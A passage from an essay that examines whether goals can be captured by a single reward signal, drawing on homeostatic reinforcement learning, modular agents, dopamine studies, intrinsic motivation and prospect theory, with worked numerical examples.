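One proposal, which he calls nativism, equates reward with innate signals set off by things like rich food, sex and injury. A $20 bill is then valuable only because it predicts such signals. This fits the mouse's update well, since the signals are simple and stable. But as an account of what people aim at, it implies that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal, and that science and love would matter only as ways to produce it. Yet people regard things like compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem, and can resist them when they think about it. A nativist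 could follow Turner and say that the signals only teach. That avoids the implication about the button but doesn't explain what people are aiming at.

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from the goal. They point out that nobody hands out points in nature as a video game does. The taste of an apple is just another observation, and the animal itself has to work out what it is worth. Their suggestion is that people carry targets for such things as health, money and status in addition to innate ones for food and water. Reward is the amount by which the distance to a target shrinks:

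reward = distance before − distance after

A student who wants to be a lawyer and has four exams left gets a reward of 1 for passing the next one, because her distance from the goal falls from 4 to 3. Her rewards follow from the goal she chose, so she doesn't have to compare every possible future to find the most rewarding career. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. They concede that people also do some things simply for enjoyment, such as eating more dessert when they are full.

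If reward is progress toward a goal, it is hard to explain where goals come from. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent chooses goals for the reward it expects from them, so the explanation becomes circular, as Juechems and Summerfield admit. De Font-Reaulx adds that learning a new ultimate goal seems to require some standard of success, which the ultimate goal was supposed to provide.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people adopt some goals as means to simpler ones, take others from friends and advertising, and choose partly at random. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, likewise appeals to social learning and to conditioned reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding through its association with other rewards. *Subjective functions* proposes that a higher-order objective, defined by features of the agent itself, selects the goals. This stops the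 regress at the higher-order objective, which then looks like the real target. Imitation is a better way to end the regress, because a child can pick up an ambition from a parent without judging it by a deeper goal, although nothing then makes that ambition the right one to have.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind aims at a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and uses reward signals as evidence to estimate how much of it something has. He compares this to vision. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgment is about the tree and not the retina.

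Suppose you think a donut is equally likely to have a basic value of 1 or −1, so your estimate is 0. Suppose also that a good donut tastes pleasant 90 percent of the time and a bad one 60 percent of the time. After a pleasant bite, the probability that the donut is good rises to 0.45/0.75, or 60 percent, and your estimate rises to 0.2. If you then learn that a drug would have made anything taste pleasant, the bite no longer counts as evidence and your estimate returns to 0. You would have no reason to take the drug just to get the reward signal, since it would only mislead you about what you want. Reading that the donut has 600 calories can lower your estimate without any new reward signal. In a forum comment, paul dfr adds that an agent unsure of its reward signals would have reason to avoid irreversible actions, in case it later learned it had been wrong about what was valuable.

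This protection against wireheading works only if the agent knows where its signals come from. The mouse's update rule doesn't take their source into account, so a button that sets off a signal of 1 would get a value of 1 after one press, just as the sound did. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signals are correct on average. He acknowledges that it fails if they are systematically wrong, for instance if sweetness is the signal but healthy eating has basic value.

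De Font-Reaulx argues that this is still reinforcement learning, because the standard theory is the special case in which the signal and the target are the same. That seems mathematically right, since the agent still maximizes an expected sum of numbers. It is harder to say what makes a signal misleading. He says that basic value is whatever quantity plays a certain role in motivation, and that a man could organize his life around holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. But then there might be no true amount of holiness against which to judge the man's signals, and the comparison with the tree would fail.

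### Goals without a wish for reward

If Turner is right about the trash robot, it wants trash in cans and would leave the button alone, but a reward of 1 for each piece of trash in a can may still represent its goal perfectly. Bowling and colleagues require only that a reward rank policies as the goal does, so their version of the hypothesis could be true even if no agent wanted its reward. Turner also argues that reward doesn't express how good outcomes are. That is true of the thirst penalty, which is a training reward, but the fitness measure in the same experiment does express how good outcomes are, and it is also a running total of numbers.

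The word "received" in Sutton's sentence is harder to defend. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the agents that achieved the highest fitness received a reward other than fitness, and a person never directly receives de Font-Reaulx's basic value. In Juechems and Summerfield's account, the student generates rewards that add up to her progress, but only because she already has the goal. Rewards in their account can therefore represent a goal without explaining why anyone has it.

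Littman wrote in 2015 that intelligent behavior comes from individuals that seek to maximize the reward signals they receive. This claim is more vulnerable to Turner's argument. If Turner is right, reward can produce intelligent behavior in agents that seek something else. The reward-is-enough hypothesis could still be true if its claim that abilities serve to maximize reward describes what training or evolution favors. For example, a squirrel's memory could have developed because finding nuts was rewarded, even if the squirrel cares only about the nuts.

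## Whether the goals of people and animals fit a single number

Even if nobody wants reward for its own sake, people and animals might still want things in a way that a single number can represent. Sutton's sentence is about "what we mean by goals and purposes", and we learned those words by applying them to living creatures, including ourselves, so what they want is evidence about the hypothesis.

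An example of behaviour is evidence for the hypothesis only if some other finding would count against it. Taha reports that Sutton and Haas connected changes in social norms, such as attitudes to gender equality, with an evolving system of rewards. If the reward may change whenever attitudes do, this is as hard to test as their explanation of why people take their litter home. Bowling and colleagues' requirements suggest better tests. The hypothesis would have trouble explaining a monkey that kept giving something up to trade one fruit for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first again, or a monkey that preferred a coin toss between two fruits to having either one for certain. Having many different drives is not a problem in itself, because a fixed function can combine them into one number.

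### Hunger and thirst in one formula

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give such a function. They assume that each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, the level that the body tries to maintain. The animal's drive D measures how far its body is from all the set points together:

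D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the actual level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D. (Juechems and Summerfield's reward for progress toward a goal has the same form.)

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and a rat is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴) = 18.36. One unit of food lowers the drive to 16.49, for a reward of 1.87. One unit of water lowers it to 12.73, for a reward of 5.63, so the rat drinks. The same food would be worth more to a rat that was less thirsty:

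| Units of water missing | Reward for one unit of food, with 3 missing |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 1.87 |

This fits experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which hunger inhibits sexual behavior and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The formula also makes the rat cautious. If the rat lacks only food, one unit is worth 5 and two units are worth 8, so one unit for certain is better than an even chance of two or none.

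Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the path to the set point that brings the most reward also has the smallest discounted total of drive. Suppose a rat's drive starts at 9. A direct path lowers it to 4 and then to 0, while a detour raises it to 16 and then lowers it to 0. Without discounting, both paths bring a total reward of 9, because the detour regains on the way down the 7 it lost on the way up. With γ = 0.9, the direct path brings 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6 and the detour brings −7 + 0.9 × 16 = 7.4.

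The model can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, a warning cue preceded rats' daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, as an agent in the model does if it counts all the deviations over the following hours.

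The model's success is only modest support for the hypothesis, because if the model had failed, researchers could have changed the function and kept the hypothesis. For example, the formula implies that having more than enough of something is bad. For a rat that is 3 units short of food and has enough water, a meal of 3 units is worth 9, but a meal of 7 units is worth −7. Yet animals often go on eating very fatty or sweet food after they have had enough. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a constant to the reward for such food. At the set point, another unit would normally bring −1, but with a constant of 2 it brings +1. Research on the brain's opioid system gives them independent reasons for the addition, but it still shows that evidence can refute one drive function without refuting the general claim. They also say that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or novelty,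 and that parents may sacrifice their own survival for their young.

### Several learners in one body

An animal might not combine its drives into one reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates an agent on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent has four internal levels that start at 0.5, fall by 0.004 per step and have set points of 5. It has 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four close to their set points.

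One kind of agent had a single neural network and used Keramati and Gutkin's combined reward. The other, modular kind had four networks, each learning how good every move was for one need. It added up the four values for each move and took the move with the highest sum. Both kinds had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single-reward agent needed a long initial period of random moves to perform well, while the modular agent did at least as well with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need controls the agent's movements, the agent reaches places the other networks would not have led it to, and those networks learn from what happens there. Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20. The modular agent kept the other three steady, while the single-reward agent's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover. *Having multiple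 selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up, reports similar advantages in various environments and finds that modular agents also perform well as the number of needs grows.

These are good reasons to build an agent out of several learners, and perhaps animals evolved to have several learners for the same reasons. But they don't show that the agent's overall goal needs more than one number. Dulberg and colleagues compared the agents by a single number, the average total distance from the set points, and each network in the modular agent maximized its own scalar reward.

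The test with the fixed level is also less clear than it looks, because the two kinds of agent had different rewards. For a separate network, the drive is the square of its own level's distance from the set point. The combined drive is the square root of the sum of all four distances to the fourth power. A level stuck at 20 is 15 above its set point, and 15⁴ = 50,625 is far larger than the other terms. If the agent is 3 units short of some other resource, the reward for one unit of it falls from 5 to about 0.14. Adding the four separate drives would also give a single reward, without this defect. The disturbance may therefore come partly from the formula and not from the use of one number.

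### What dopamine neurons disagree about

According to a long-standing theory, dopamine neurons all broadcast the same prediction error. Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues as evidence against a uniform signal. In that paper, individual neurons carry errors specific to different features of a situation.

But different errors can come from the same reward. Suppose a sound and a light together announce a piece of cheese worth 1, and a mouse has learned to expect 0.7 from the sound and 0.1 from the light. Suppose also that one neuron tracks the sound, another tracks the light, and each subtracts its expectation from half the reward. The sound neuron's error is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the light neuron's is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The first error indicates that the cheese was worse than expected and the second that it was better, but they add up to the ordinary error of 1 − 0.8 =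 0.2.

Separate signals for food and water would be more of a challenge to DeWeese's suggestion that dopamine is the brain's common currency. But even with separate signals, the animal might trade food against water in a way that one number describes, and only its choices could show whether it does.

### Drives as minimum requirements

Hamidi and Deacon agree that having many drives doesn't refute the hypothesis. They object that a drive is often a minimum requirement to meet, not a quantity to maximize, because bodily variables have lethal limits. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget".

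Suppose a bird that forages finds 10 seeds a day and has a 2 percent chance of being killed, while a bird that stays in its nest finds nothing and is safe. If the bird's average risk can be at most 1 percent, it does best by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to forage, which gives it an average of 5 seeds at a 1 percent risk. As in Szepesvári's example of profit and emissions, no reward makes the coin toss better than both fixed choices, even if the reward depends on history.

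This is correct as mathematics, but lethal limits don't imply a goal of this kind. A bird dies when its own reserves run out, not when its average risk exceeds some figure. Suppose it needs 10 seeds to survive the night, and it can have either 8 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 12. Both options average 8 seeds, but the bird should gamble, because it would die with 8 seeds just as it would with 4. A reward of 1 for being alive at dawn expresses this minimum requirement, and the bird only has to keep track of how much it has eaten. Seeds beyond the tenth add nothing to the reward, so the bird is maximizing its chance of survival rather than the number of seeds it eats.

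Hamidi and Deacon's argument therefore depends on animals limiting risk itself. A bird with a strict limit of 1 percent would accept a 1 percent risk for one extra seed but refuse a 1.1 percent risk for a thousand. Biologists could look for that pattern. Finding that a bird forages on half of all days would not be enough, because a bird that goes out whenever its reserves are low may do the same without choosing at random.

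### Variety for its own sake

Babies babble and wave their arms without any obvious external reward. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* uses such behavior to question whether living agents maximize reward. A common answer is that curiosity leads to larger rewards later. Under the paper's maximum occupancy principle, animals instead seek food and safety so that they can keep doing many different things.

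*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* gives the formula, which has the form of an ordinary return. It is a discounted sum in which each step adds more if the agent was less likely to take that action, or if the next state was less predictable. Suppose an agent chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin. Its choice of action adds −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, whichever move it makes. If it always makes the same move, the choice adds −ln 1 = 0. Tossing the coin is therefore better than always making either move, as with the manager's unpredictable fire drill. No reward that depends only on what has happened can express this goal.

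Animals that valued unpredictability in this way would be a real counterexample to the hypothesis, but it is hard to show that any do. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports on people who explored a virtual world without any explicit reward. Adults scored higher than all the trained agents on three measures, including entropy (roughly, the variety of what they did or encountered) and empowerment (how much influence they had over what happened next). Adults who explored more successfully also scored higher on these measures. But someone looking for hidden treasure will also go to many different places, so the scores don't show that anyone wanted variety itself.

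### Games, parks and cafés

People also pursue goals that have little to do with bodily needs. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues study games that people invent, and represent each game as a program that produces reward. For example, a child might decide to build a tower and then throw balls at it from behind the bed, with one point for each block that falls. A program can check that the tower was finished before the first throw and that the child stayed behind the bed, so its reward depends on what happened earlier in the game. Abel and Ho see representing goals as programs as close in spirit to Sutton's hypothesis but with more structure.

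Games are favorable examples for the hypothesis, though, because their inventors often decide how to keep score. The score may also not reflect why someone plays. A father who lets his daughter win understands the scoring but has a goal other than winning.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that a person's goal determines which differences between experiences matter, and so determines the states. They object to the usual order in reinforcement learning, which is to describe the world as a set of states first and then assign rewards to them. Suppose you can walk to the park by six routes. If you only want to get there, all six are equivalent. If you also want coffee on the way, they fall into two groups, those that pass a café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call such groups telic states, from the Greek word for purpose. In the general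 version, each group contains probability distributions over experiences, and the agent considers all the distributions in a group equally good.

This account need not conflict with a single number. A reward of 1 for reaching the park with coffee, and 0 otherwise, divides the routes in the same way. But this account does affect the argument over Markov rewards, because the manager's two signs refute the hypothesis only if the state is fixed before the goal. Here it never is, because the goal determines what the agent needs to remember. Amir and colleagues predict that such an agent would learn more quickly to visit several places in order and within time limits. A conventional agent would need a very large set of states to keep track of all the visits and intervals.

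Amir and colleagues treat maximizing reward as just one kind of goal, and one of their other examples can't be reduced to it. Suppose the left lever on a machine wins 70 percent of the time and the right lever 30 percent. Pulling the left lever every time wins 7 games out of 10 on average. But people in such experiments often match the odds, pulling the left lever about 70 percent of the time, which wins only 5.8. Amir and colleagues derive a similar mixture for an agent that wants a particular expected number of wins. If it wants 5, always pulling left gives too many and always pulling right gives too few, so it should pull each lever half the time. This mixture is better than either pure choice, and no reward expresses the goal.

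This is a weak explanation of what people do, because the mixture matches the odds only if the target is 5.8 wins. With a target of 5, the agent pulls the left lever half the time, and with a target of 7 it always pulls it. It seems more likely that people want to win as often as they can but choose a poor strategy.

### Inconsistent choices

The best-known evidence against rational choice also raises the question of whether a strange choice reveals a strange goal or a mistake. In *Prospect theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked some people to imagine that they had been given 1,000 Israeli pounds and had to choose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. Others imagined that they had been given 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups faced the same choice,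 between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Most of the first group took the certain option, while most of the second gambled.

The two majorities' choices rule out any reward based only on the final amount, but they don't refute the reward hypothesis, because a reward based on gains and losses fits both. For example, suppose a gain is worth its square root and a loss is worth minus twice the square root of its size. A certain gain of 500 is then worth 22.4 and the gamble 15.8, while a certain loss of 500 is worth −44.7 and the gamble −31.6. Keramati and Gutkin admit that their drive function doesn't yet account for this difference between gains and losses, and suggest that a more general one could.

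Choices that change with the wording alone are harder to fit to a single number. People may prefer a medical program when they hear how many patients it will save, and reject it when they hear how many will die, even though the outcome is the same. A defender could say that the wording is one of the things people care about, but hardly anyone would describe their own goals that way.

Bowling and colleagues give a better reply, that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. A chess player who blunders still wants to win. But if we take consistent choices to reveal people's goals and always treat inconsistent ones as mistakes, no choice can count against the claim that goals are consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes, which makes this problem worse.

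The reply is legitimate if we can identify mistakes without already assuming the requirements. One way is to show people their conflicting choices and ask whether they want to change either. Someone who notices that both programs save the same number of patients will probably treat the difference between their choices as a mistake. But the manager with one box of fruit may understand the argument for independence and still want to toss a coin, and someone who prefers the certain million in Allais's example may understand it and still prefer the million. If people keep such preferences after hearing the case against them, it is hard to call the preferences mistakes, and they count against the hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues interpret it.

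Researchers cannot ask a rat to reconsider its choices, but they can give it more practice. A mistake that loses it food should become rarer as the rat learns. A pattern of choices that persists through long training is therefore better evidence of what the rat wants, although it may also mean that the rat has reached the limit of what it can learn.
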